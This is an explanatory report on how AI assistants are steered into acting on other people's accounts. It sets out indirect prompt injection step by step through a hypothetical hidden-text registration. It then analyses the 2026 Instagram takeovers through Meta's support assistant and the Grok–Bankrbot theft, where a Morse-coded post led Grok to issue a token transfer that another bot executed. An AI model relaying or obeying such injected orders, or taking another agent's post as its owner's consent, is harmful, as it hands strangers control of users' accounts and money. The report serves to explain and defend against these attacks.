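# How AI assistants are manipulated into using other people's services and accounts

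## How an assistant comes to act on accounts, and how outsiders reach it

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and can also use other software, called tools, to look things up or take actions. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and the customer service assistants that many companies run. These products now log in to websites, send email, issue refunds and make payments. An account action is anything that changes or uses an account on a service, such as registering, logging in, resetting a password, sending messages, buying something or transferring money.

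Outsiders have found two ways to make assistants act on accounts without a request from anyone entitled to make one. They write text that the assistant obeys, or they exploit faults in the software around the model. Both methods depend on how a model's output, which is only text, becomes an action on somebody's account.

### From text to action

A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. That text is called its context. An assistant's context holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation with the user, and any web pages, emails or documents the assistant has fetched.

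To send an email or take any other action, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as the recipient and the message. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the model's context. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on the Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs the matching code; it sends the output back to the model; and the model either writes its answer or makes another call. Cancelling an order might take several rounds, one to find the order, one to check whether it has shipped, and one to cancel it.

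The software that carries out the call also uses the credentials, which often never reach the model. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, has a secure form for usernames and passwords. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, what the user types there goes directly to the browser and is not visible to the model. Hiding the password does little to limit what the assistant can do after the login, because the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

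Before a tool call is executed, ordinary software can run an authorization check, which tests whether the requester is entitled to the action, regardless of what the model concludes. For example, a shop's code can check that the logged-in customer owns an order before refunding it. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in details that the application already knows. If the order number is known, the refund tool should have no field for it, and the code should supply it. OpenAI recommends this to make tools more reliable, but it also improves security, because text in the context cannot redirect a refund to another order if the model does not choose the order number.

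### Five kinds of access

How much damage a misdirected tool call can do depends on whose credentials stand behind it. Five arrangements matter for the cases on record.

A company that puts an assistant on its help desk may give it privileged support tools that work on the company's own systems. OpenAI's examples of tools a developer might offer a model include looking up the account details for a given user ID and refunding a lost order. A tool that resets passwords would work the same way. These tools use the company's credentials, which may give access to every customer's account. Unless the company has written an authorization check, only the model's judgement prevents a customer from using the tools on someone else's account. Outsiders can reach the assistant through the chat window, which is open to anyone who claims to be a customer.

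A connector lets an assistant use another service, such as email or cloud storage, after the user approves the link once. OpenAI gives the example of tracking a package with details from a connected email account. A connector gives access to less data than a support tool does, since its credentials open one person's data rather than a whole customer base's. But anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the assistant will read when it reads the inbox.

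The third arrangement needs no special link. When someone logs in to a website, the site starts a logged-in session, during which it accepts requests from that browser as coming from the account holder. An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension whose assistant can read pages and click or type within those sessions. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* explains that browsers treat clicks and keystrokes as the user's, so an assistant that clicks and types inherits the user's identity. Two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a one-time code, protects the login but not the session that follows, unless the site asks for the code again.

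Products differ in which sessions they expose. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies (the small files by which a site recognises a returning browser) and does not use the logins on the user's device. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes the desktop app's browser, which has its own state, from a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions. A separate browser starts with no logins, so an attacker can reach only the accounts the user has since opened in it. OpenAI's 2026 notice on the end of its Atlas browser, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, asked users to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data.

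A skill file is a text file of instructions that an assistant loads to learn a new task, such as how to use a particular website. It contains no credentials, but it lets its author place text where the assistant expects to find instructions. The assistant may then use whatever access it already has, or sign up for more. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies the underlying assumption that agents make about add-ons in general, which is that installed tools and packages are benign.

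In the last arrangement, the assistant has no access to the account in question and can only post messages, but a second bot reads those messages and carries out the commands in them. The second bot may check which account posted a command and still be unable to identify who persuaded the assistant to post it. Chu lists misplaced trust between agents as a separate class of weakness, in which one agent accepts another's message because of the sender's role or rank.

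### Prompt injection, confused deputies and software flaws

Prompt injection is text from someone without authority that an assistant treats as an instruction. The injection is direct if that person types it to the assistant, and indirect if they put it in content the assistant reads. The planted text that carries the instruction is called the payload.

Early discussion of direct manipulation was mostly about users who talked a chatbot out of its rules. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, from 2023, mentions a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential starting instructions. The risk is greater when the assistant has support tools, because the user may be trying to get into somebody else's account.

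Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text hidden in a web page the user had open could make Bing Chat try to coax the user into revealing their real name. They tested email and tool calling only on mock applications, which could not reach any real system.

Web developers had faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. They solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because a model processes everything in its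 context as tokens from which to predict the next one. Developers can label which text came from whom, and OpenAI's developers, quoted by Vice, wrote in 2023 that labels gave them a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". David C accepts that labels make attacks harder but doubts that anything will stop them altogether.

He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that has more privileges than the requester and is tricked into using them on the requester's behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same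 directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user could then have directed output only to places he was entitled to use. An assistant that reads a stranger's web page while logged in as its user has much the same problem, but in a worse form. The person who exploited the compiler at Tymshare had invoked it himself, whereas the attacker in an indirect injection never makes a request, and his text takes effect under the authority of a user who wanted something else. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what they can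 do rather than hoping to fix them. Whether the fault lies in the model or in its permissions is still disputed.

Some attacks exploit a flaw in the software around the model instead of deceiving the model with text planted in a web page. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes a flaw through which another browser extension could send Claude commands as if it were the user. The assistant then treats the commands as it should treat a user's requests, because the software has wrongly identified them as the user's. Developers can fix such a flaw in code, without making the model better at recognising deceptive text.

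### An invented example: the unwanted registration

Suppose a woman reading hiking boot reviews in an AI browser asks the assistant to summarise the page. Someone has hidden a paragraph there, in text the same colour as the background, with instructions to register her on a site she has never heard of. Her email address is already in the assistant's context. The attack works only if all of the following steps succeed.

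1. The assistant makes a tool call to read the page, and the browser returns all of the text, including the hidden paragraph. Software could scan the result at this point. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that do so: when one detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user.

2. The context now contains a request for a summary and an instruction to register. The model's training is the check here, since developers train models to ignore instructions of this sort. Training can fail, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* includes the warning that Claude may take hidden instructions for legitimate requests from the user.

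3. The model emits a tool call to open the unknown site. A site permission could stop it. By default OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it visits a new website, although she can choose to have ChatGPT review addresses for her, or to allow every site. In one version of Claude's side panel, as Anthropic explains, the user can approve a plan that names the sites Claude may use, and any other site needs a further approval.

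4. Further tool calls type her address into the form and press the button. Software could compare these actions with the original request, and nobody needs to fill in a form to summarise a page. Anthropic runs a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, for exactly this comparison. The assistant could also ask the user. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seek confirmation before actions that create a financial, legal or account commitment, which leaves open whether a free registration would count.

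5. The site receives a properly completed form and creates the account. A careful site would first email a link to the address and wait for its owner to click. This check works only if the assistant cannot open her mail. With an email connector, or a logged-in session in the next tab, it might be able to click the link itself.

6. The assistant returns a good summary of the boot reviews, and the woman may notice nothing. A log of tool calls would show the registration to anyone who looked, too late to prevent it but perhaps in time to spare the next reader.

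A stricter design would have intervened before the third step. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The author of the boot page has no right to type in this woman's browser, so the assistant would lose that right after reading the page. The rule is attractive because nobody has to recognise the payload, but an assistant that loses its tools on reading a stranger's page cannot book a table from a restaurant's website.

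The remaining checks vary in strength. Probes, training and comparing actions with requests all rely on a model's reading of text, so an attacker can keep rewording the payload until one of them fails. Rewording has no effect on a fixed list of permitted sites. A confirmation prompt depends on the user's attention, and users can turn many prompts off. In the mode that Anthropic calls "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

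### What each kind of evidence can prove

A real incident proves that an attack worked on a product in use, but it doesn't give a success rate, because failed attempts seldom come to light. A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack was possible in the version and settings tested. It doesn't show that criminals have used the attack, and the vendor may have blocked it since. Counts of planted instructions on the open web or in email are good evidence that people are attempting attacks, but not that any assistant obeyed. Only a controlled test yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted, and that rate applies only to the attacks tested. For example, Anthropic retired one evaluation after no attack in it worked on its newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A stronger set of attacks then sometimes succeeded against Opus 5 when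 it ran without added safeguards.

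## The Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, outsiders got into other people's Instagram accounts by asking for help from an AI support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner. The tool could act on accounts with Meta's authority, and people who said they were locked out could open a chat with it. Meta told state regulators that the takeovers might have affected as many as 20,225 people. The main events are well documented, but the cause is disputed. Many press reports say attackers persuaded the chatbot to help them, whereas Meta blames a missing check in other software.

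### What Meta let the assistant do

Meta's customers had long complained about support. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), wrote that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI assistant on Facebook to help people recover accounts, change settings and manage profiles. It had also improved account recovery by getting better at recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations, and by letting users send an optional selfie video to help prove their identity. Meta credited these improvements with raising the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year.

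Meta released the assistant widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) said the assistant would typically reply in under five seconds and could, among other things, reset users' passwords and update their profile settings. Such actions would come to Instagram only "in the future", according to the same announcement. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the US and Canada.

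Helping people who can't log in is riskier than helping a logged-in user change a password, because the logged-in user has already given some proof of identity. Without that proof, either the assistant or the software behind it has to determine whether the person in the chat owns the account.

It is not entirely clear which product the attackers used. Journalists called it the Meta AI support assistant. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls it High Touch Support (HTS) and describes it as an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Internal documents quoted by the New York Times mention an experiment named "IG Forgot Password Chat". These names probably refer to the login help that Meta had announced in March, or to parts of it, although the letter does not make the connection.

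### How a stranger received the reset link

The best public description of the attack comes from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home. During a password reset, he chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let him reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers, describes a similar video. The attacker in it sent much the same message that the account's owner could have sent after losing an old mailbox, and did not argue with the assistant or try to override its instructions.

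The use of a VPN suggests that the system gave some weight to location. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects the VPN with Meta's remark in December about familiar locations. It also cites the technology site Neowin, which claimed that an attacker's apparent location had to match the target's. Meta's letter does not confirm this. If this is true, the safeguard gave little protection to public figures, whose home towns are easy to look up.

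According to Meta, a user could ask HTS to send a password reset link to "their email address". The system should have rejected the request if the address given differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it did not compare the two addresses properly and sent the link to whatever address the requester had supplied. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

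The video and Meta's letter describe the attack differently, and the difference affects which fix would work. In the video, the assistant adds a new address to the account and sends it a code. In the letter, the system sends a link to an address not connected to the account, and Meta does not mention adding one. Checking the address against the one on file would stop the attack in the letter, but it might not stop the one in the video, because the assistant would have just added the new address to the account. Meta has published too little to tell whether the attackers had two methods or the video and the letter describe the same process from outside and inside.

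An unconfirmed claim, based on very few sources, is that attackers also used AI-generated selfie videos to get past identity checks. Meta did accept selfie videos for account recovery, so attackers could have tried forged ones. However, neither Meta's letter nor Krebs on Security's description of the Telegram video mentions a selfie, and attackers wouldn't have needed one if the system sent the link to any address it was given.

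### The victims and the count

Most people learned of the takeovers from a few defaced accounts. Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, posts deriding President Trump and declaring the White House to be "under Shiite control" appeared on the Obama White House's Instagram account, which had been dormant since 2017. Pro-Iranian messages also appeared on the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media reported that the cosmetics retailer Sephora was also a victim. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times report based partly on internal Meta documents, named another, the home security company SimpliSafe.

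Meta disputes the best-known example. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but denied that they had used this method. The New York Times's wording also varies. The passage reproduced in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* includes the Obama account among those that the internal documents count as affected, but the corresponding sentence in Isaac and Tan's version in the Malaysian newspaper The Star names only SimpliSafe and the Space Force official. Bentivegna's account is therefore the safer example.

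Other attackers wanted the usernames. Short Instagram names, many of them registered in the service's first years, sell for thousands of dollars, and The Next Web reported that members of the Telegram channels were advertising common first names and the names of countries. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars. Nobody has verified that figure, and sellers had reason to inflate it. Some victims told 404 Media that they could find no way to reach a human about their problem.

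Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. In the Nebraska letter, which reports 37 people affected in that state, Meta said it had counted users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had "likely" entered. Meta called the number an upper bound because some of the resets may have been made by the accounts' real owners, using the tool as intended. SecurityWeek reported this caveat. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), a report on the Maine filing in the newsletter this week in security, instead gave the number as a minimum, "at least 20,225".

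Isaac and Tan found three figures in the internal documents: about 34,000 accounts were affected, attackers breached about 20,000 of these, and more than 3,500 had their usernames taken over and changed. The 20,000 figure is close to the one Meta filed. The quoted parts of the documents include no explanation of the other 14,000 or so, but according to the headline that GigaLaw reproduces, hackers changed the passwords of all 34,000. Most likely, someone reset the password in those 14,000 cases but could not log in, perhaps often because the owner had two-factor authentication.

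The username figure gives a rough lower limit on the number of hostile takeovers. The documents describe these names as taken over, and a rightful owner who has just recovered an account has little reason to rename it at once. This suggests that the number of hostile takeovers is between about 3,500 and 20,225. It may well be near the top of that range, because attackers who wanted to post propaganda or read messages would have left the username alone.

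What the intruders read is unknown. According to the Nebraska letter, they may have been able to access direct messages, dates of birth, contact details and linked services. Meta says in the letter that it is "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed", which does not rule out that the intruders looked at some of it. However, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called a rumour that attackers had exposed world leaders' private messages "totally false", as reported in IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'*.

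### Whether two-factor authentication held

Early reports disagreed about accounts with two-factor authentication. On 1 June, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address also let the attackers complete the second authentication step. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* also reported that the method bypassed the protection. It cited software researcher Jane Manchun Wong, who said someone had taken over one of her secondary accounts, which had a four-letter name, even though two-factor authentication was on.

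The evidence that the second login step kept attackers out is stronger. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled that step. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video told their followers the same thing, and people promoting an exploit have no obvious reason to understate it. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to make clear that attackers had used password resets to target accounts with the second step enabled "but not compromised" them.

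A reset without a login also explains much of the confusion. The owner of a protected account could see a changed password or a warning from Instagram and conclude that somebody had got in. Wong's report of an unexplained password change on her main account fits this pattern, but her report about the secondary account does not. She may have lost that account in some other way, or the protection may have failed in some cases.

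Meta's total of 20,225 includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether attackers ever got past that protection. Two-factor authentication probably did generally stop this attack, but there is at least one unexplained public report of attackers getting past it.

### When the method spread and when it stopped working

The sources give three different starting points. In its Maine filing, Meta says the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, just over six weeks later. Engadget and IBTimes UK reported that 404 Media had seen Telegram messages dating back to March. Isaac and Tan wrote that hackers discovered the bug in May, but the caption to their photograph and the passage in GigaLaw both give March.

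Some of this disagreement disappears when discovery, use and publicity are treated as separate events. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May. A small group could have known about it long before then. If the talk in March was about the same flaw, someone found it within days of the assistant's wide release. That is plausible, but it depends on messages that only 404 Media is known to have examined.

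Meta has not explained why it chose 17 April. The date might mark the first suspicious reset, or the day the faulty code went into service. Even a suspicious reset on that date would not prove that an attack had happened, because Meta accepts that some of the resets it counted may have been legitimate. The filing is good evidence that the flaw existed by mid-April, but weaker evidence that criminals were already using it. The description "months-long" in this week in security goes beyond what the filing supports.

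The end date is also contested. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it identified the attack, and Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. But on 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, according to Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026). Members of the Telegram channels told one another that the exploit still worked. Some claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and that programs could still reach the assistant without it.

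Meta's clean-up probably caused some of the later reports. The company required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords, and Stone said that some people might receive reset notices or have to answer security questions. A user who knew only that the old password no longer worked could easily have mistaken this for a hack. Other reports may have come from owners who were slow to notice a takeover from the week before.

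Neither explanation covers every case. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, reported a stolen username, but it is unclear from Android Authority's article when she lost it. The people who said the exploit still worked were anonymous, and some of the same channels were selling stolen usernames. Meta's lawyer made her statement to a state attorney general under her own name, so her version deserves more weight. However, no outside researcher has published a test of the system after 31 May that would confirm it.

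### Prompt injection or a missing check

Several security specialists blamed the assistant's handling of the request. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called the incident a form of prompt injection, according to *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026), a Ukrainian-language bzh.life article relaying a Guardian report. Ian Goldin of Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, compared the incident to social engineering, in which a caller persuades a human support worker to open someone else's account. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as people and as vulnerable to trickery.

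Meta rejects that diagnosis. It wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in the separate code that should have checked the email address. Stone also told the New York Times that some internal back-end checks had failed, but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The attack was a prompt injection in the broad sense. It spread so fast because it was a direct injection, which anyone who could type a sentence could try. But the term usually suggests text that makes a model depart from its task, and these attackers asked for something close to the task itself. Meta built HTS to send reset links to people who said they were locked out. Without independent proof of identity, even a very suspicious reader could not have told an honest request from a dishonest one by its wording.

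Meta's explanation accounts for this better. If the software behind the assistant never properly compared the two addresses, a plain request would be enough, as the videos appear to show. It also explains why two-factor authentication protected accounts, since the faulty code controlled the password reset and not the login that followed.

Meta's explanation still has gaps. The assistant accepted an email address from someone who had not proved they owned the account, although Meta already had the owner's address and its code could have filled it in. Meta may have allowed this because some locked-out users have lost access to their old mailbox. But a tool for those users needs another proof of ownership, and Meta has not said what proof it meant to require. Meta's letter also does not explain why the assistant in the video agreed to link a new address to the account. If that was part of its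 intended job, comparing addresses correctly would not have been enough to protect accounts.

The letter's argument also depends on what "the tool itself" means. Meta says there that the vulnerability was in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", and it switched off the AI-assisted tool to stop the attack. Whether the assistant was at fault depends partly on whether "the assistant" means only the model or the whole system that customers deal with. Meta had a commercial interest in the narrower meaning. Isaac and Tan note that in early June, while it was dealing with the takeovers, the company introduced a "business agent" that lets other firms hand customer service to automated chatbots.

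The Next Web blamed automation more generally, and argued that a human support worker would have verified the caller's identity before making the change. Perhaps most would have, but human staff have also given accounts away. The same article mentions attackers who bribed telecom employees to transfer victims' phone numbers. Others pointed to Meta's recent layoffs. Android Authority repeated unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%, but nobody has produced evidence that the cuts led to this bug.

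Meta has not published enough to settle the dispute. It would need to say whether the model could see the address on file, because better judgement would not have helped much if it couldn't. If the model could see the address and passed on a different one anyway, its judgement failed along with the code. Meta would also need to say whether it had instructed the model to verify owners, whether the model ever refused a stranger's request, and whether an ordinary web form used the same faulty code. If a form did, attackers could have exploited the bug without a chatbot.

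On the present evidence, Meta is probably right about the immediate cause. A missing comparison explains the known facts with the fewest assumptions, and Meta gave that explanation in a formal notice to a state law officer. Stone's broader statement, that the AI agent was not the cause, is harder to accept because Meta chose to let the agent take an address from a stranger and start a password reset with it, and nobody outside the company can yet check how the agent handled this.

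### Remedies and what followed

Meta first cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had generated, so attackers could no longer use them. It then required users of all potentially affected accounts to authenticate themselves before they could get in, and told the affected users to reset their passwords through verified channels.

Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its services. It gave no date for the relaunch. The internal documents suggest that the shutdown was narrow. According to Isaac and Tan, staff agreed to pause only the "IG Forgot Password Chat" experiment. All other products and ways into the support system stayed available. This does not necessarily contradict Meta's statement in the letter that it had disabled the tool. If the experiment was the Instagram entrance to HTS, pausing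 it would have closed the route the attackers used while the assistant kept working elsewhere. It would also mean that Meta was assuming, before it had finished its review, that only that entrance lacked the check.

Instagram began emailing warnings in the first days of June. In the Maine filing, Meta said it would send formal notices to consumers on 19 June, nearly three weeks after it discovered the attack. Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

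Stone said Meta was notifying regulators. The public records in Maine and Nebraska contain only Meta's own statements, with no finding by either attorney general. ClassActionU, a site that recruits claimants for lawsuits, has invited affected users to join a class action against Meta, but the invitation does not show that anyone has sued.

Such claimants could have trouble identifying a promise that Meta broke, as an older case suggests. In January 2026 a federal judge in California, William Orrick, dismissed all claims in a proposed class action by Facebook users who blamed Meta for failing to protect their accounts from hackers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he found they had not identified any broken promise in Meta's terms of service, and that he let them try again with more explicit allegations. Instagram users who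 sued over the support tool could at least cite Meta's written admission that its system sent reset links to the wrong people.

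## The crypto transfers ordered through Grok and Bankrbot

On 4 May 2026, an outsider used Grok, the chatbot that the AI company xAI runs on the social network X, to take cryptocurrency worth about $150,000 to $200,000. Unlike Meta's support assistant, which could reset passwords itself, Grok could not move money and could only write posts. A second bot, Bankrbot, treated one of those posts as a payment order and carried it out.

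### A wallet for every X account

Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions. A user tags the bot in a public post and asks it to buy, sell or send something. According to *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a case study by Privy, which supplied the wallets, a user's first exchange with the bot creates a wallet tied to their X account. The wallet is held on a server, so the user never handles the secret keys that sign transfers, and Bankrbot can make transactions on the user's behalf.

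Grok replies to strangers in public all day, and it could order transfers from its wallet simply by posting. An attacker could therefore spend its funds by getting it to post a transfer order, without breaking into its account, whereas the main danger for a human user of this arrangement is a stolen X login.

Grok's wallet held money because of an earlier exchange. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new crypto token that Bankr could create, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB). Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user then launched the token through Bankr, but Privy credits Grok with setting off the launch. Grok's reply, which ForkLog reproduces, reads as advice on a name and ticker. If Bankrbot launched the token because of that reply, it was already treating Grok's suggestions as orders.

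A share of the fees from trading in DRB went to Grok's wallet. Within a week, the fees had passed $500,000, and users had prompted Grok to name 16 more tokens.

### The earlier loss in March 2025

Somebody seems to have taken money from the wallet on the day DRB launched. Peaster, writing a week later, reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) in trading fees. Bankr's co-founder, who goes by Deployer or 0xDeployer, then announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok to "safeguard Grok's future clanker fees". Clanker is the software Bankr used to launch tokens.

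Other reports of the restriction do not mention a theft. ForkLog, citing the crypto news site The Block, attributes the restriction to the 17 tokens. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that collects news articles automatically, also covers the tokens and records no harm. But ForkLog quotes Deployer as saying that Grok was not designed for managing a wallet responsibly and "protecting its funds", a complaint that makes more sense after a theft than after the creation of surplus tokens. The earlier exploit probably happened, though Peaster is the only source for the amount, which was small compared with the fees that followed.

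CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the fullest account of the 2026 theft, reports Deployer's explanation that an earlier version of Bankr's software had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies. The rule was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, but the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the software.

### The transfer of 4 May 2026

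The attack began with a Bankr Club membership, which Bankr sells as an NFT, a unique digital token that a wallet can hold and pass on. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker gave Grok's wallet one of these NFTs, which switched on the full set of transfer tools. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, adds that the NFT also lifted the standard limits on transfers.

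CryptoSlate reports that the attacker "identified" a membership NFT in a wallet associated with Grok, which suggests that the NFT was already there. Most other accounts, including AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, describe the NFT as a gift, but several of them may draw on the same posts, so their number is weak evidence. A gift would be the more serious flaw, because it would mean that a stranger could expand the powers of someone else's wallet without the owner's permission by sending it an NFT. Blockchain transfers are public, so the wallet's history should show when the NFT arrived and who sent it.

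Next, the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Its exact wording is not publicly available. The post was gone before CryptoSlate could review it, and according to BeInCrypto, the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer. Descriptions of the message are therefore reconstructed from other people's posts and from what the two bots did next. CryptoSlate mentions noisy formatting around the code, and perhaps tricks that split the text into pieces for Grok to join.

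The reconstructions also differ on what the attacker asked for. Rivera Campos describes a request to translate. According to the AI Incident Database, the user allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot, while BeInCrypto writes that the message instructed Grok to authorise a large payment. Grok did a harmless language task in the first version and also passed on an order in the other two, possibly without detecting that this would move money.

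Grok's public reply translated the code into plain English. It tagged Bankrbot and gave an amount (3 billion DRB) and a receiving address. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner. According to Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, Bankrbot checked that the wallet held the membership NFT, then signed the transfer and sent it to Base, the blockchain where DRB trades. The transfer is the best documented step, because Bankrbot announced it on X and the public ledger records it. The recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost at once.

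### What the tokens were worth and how much came back

All the accounts report 3 billion tokens, but they give different values for them. BeInCrypto gives roughly $150,000 in one sentence and nearly $174,000 in another. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, the AI Incident Database about $200,000, and Cryptoast about $210,000.

The estimates most likely differ because the price moved during the theft. According to a Cryptopolitan article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, DRB traded very thinly, and its price crashed when the recipient sold, then recovered. For 3 billion tokens, the difference between $150,000 and $200,000 is less than two thousandths of a cent per token, so valuations taken before and during the sale could easily differ by that much. Multiplying the holding by the market price also overstates what a thief can collect, since selling so many tokens in a thin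 market drives the price down.

The attacker returned most of the money. Deployer said 80% had been returned and Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* puts the share at 80% to 88%, paid in ETH and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, but notes that no official statement had fully verified the details. The Cryptopolitan article says all of it was returned. Because the attacker repaid in other currencies, the percentage depends on the value assigned to the stolen DRB, which may explain part of the disagreement.

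According to reports cited by CryptoSlate, the attacker kept some of the funds as an informal bug bounty, a reward companies pay people who report security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected such descriptions and called the case theft. The group said, according to BeInCrypto, that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The recovery therefore depended on identifying the attacker, and a thief who hid his identity better could have kept everything.

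Discrepancies like these are common in reports of AI incidents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. In the Grok case, the errors and gaps concern the price, the NFT and the deleted post, and don't cast doubt on the transfer itself.

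### A translation taken as consent

Bankr called the attack a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. That description is accurate but incomplete, and it implies that the failure was Grok's. If the attacker asked only for a translation, Grok fulfilled a legitimate request. The decoded sentence became an instruction when it was read by Bankrbot, which could move money.

The Morse code has received more attention than it deserves. Rivera Campos, whose employer, Giskard, sells tests for encoded attacks, argues that the encoding got the order past Grok's safety filters. She may be right, but nobody has shown that the same request in plain English would have failed. Peaster describes the March 2025 exploit without mentioning any encoding. A better filter on Grok would have blocked one way of getting the order posted, but any other request that made Grok post the same sentence,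 such as a spelling exercise or a quotation, would have worked as well.

Bankrbot correctly identified the order as coming from Grok's account, but wrongly treated this as confirmation that the wallet's owner wanted the payment. That inference is usually safe with a human account holder, because people seldom post payment orders without meaning to, but not with a chatbot that writes what strangers ask for. The membership check confirmed that the wallet was allowed to make transfers, but not that anyone entitled to the money had requested this one.

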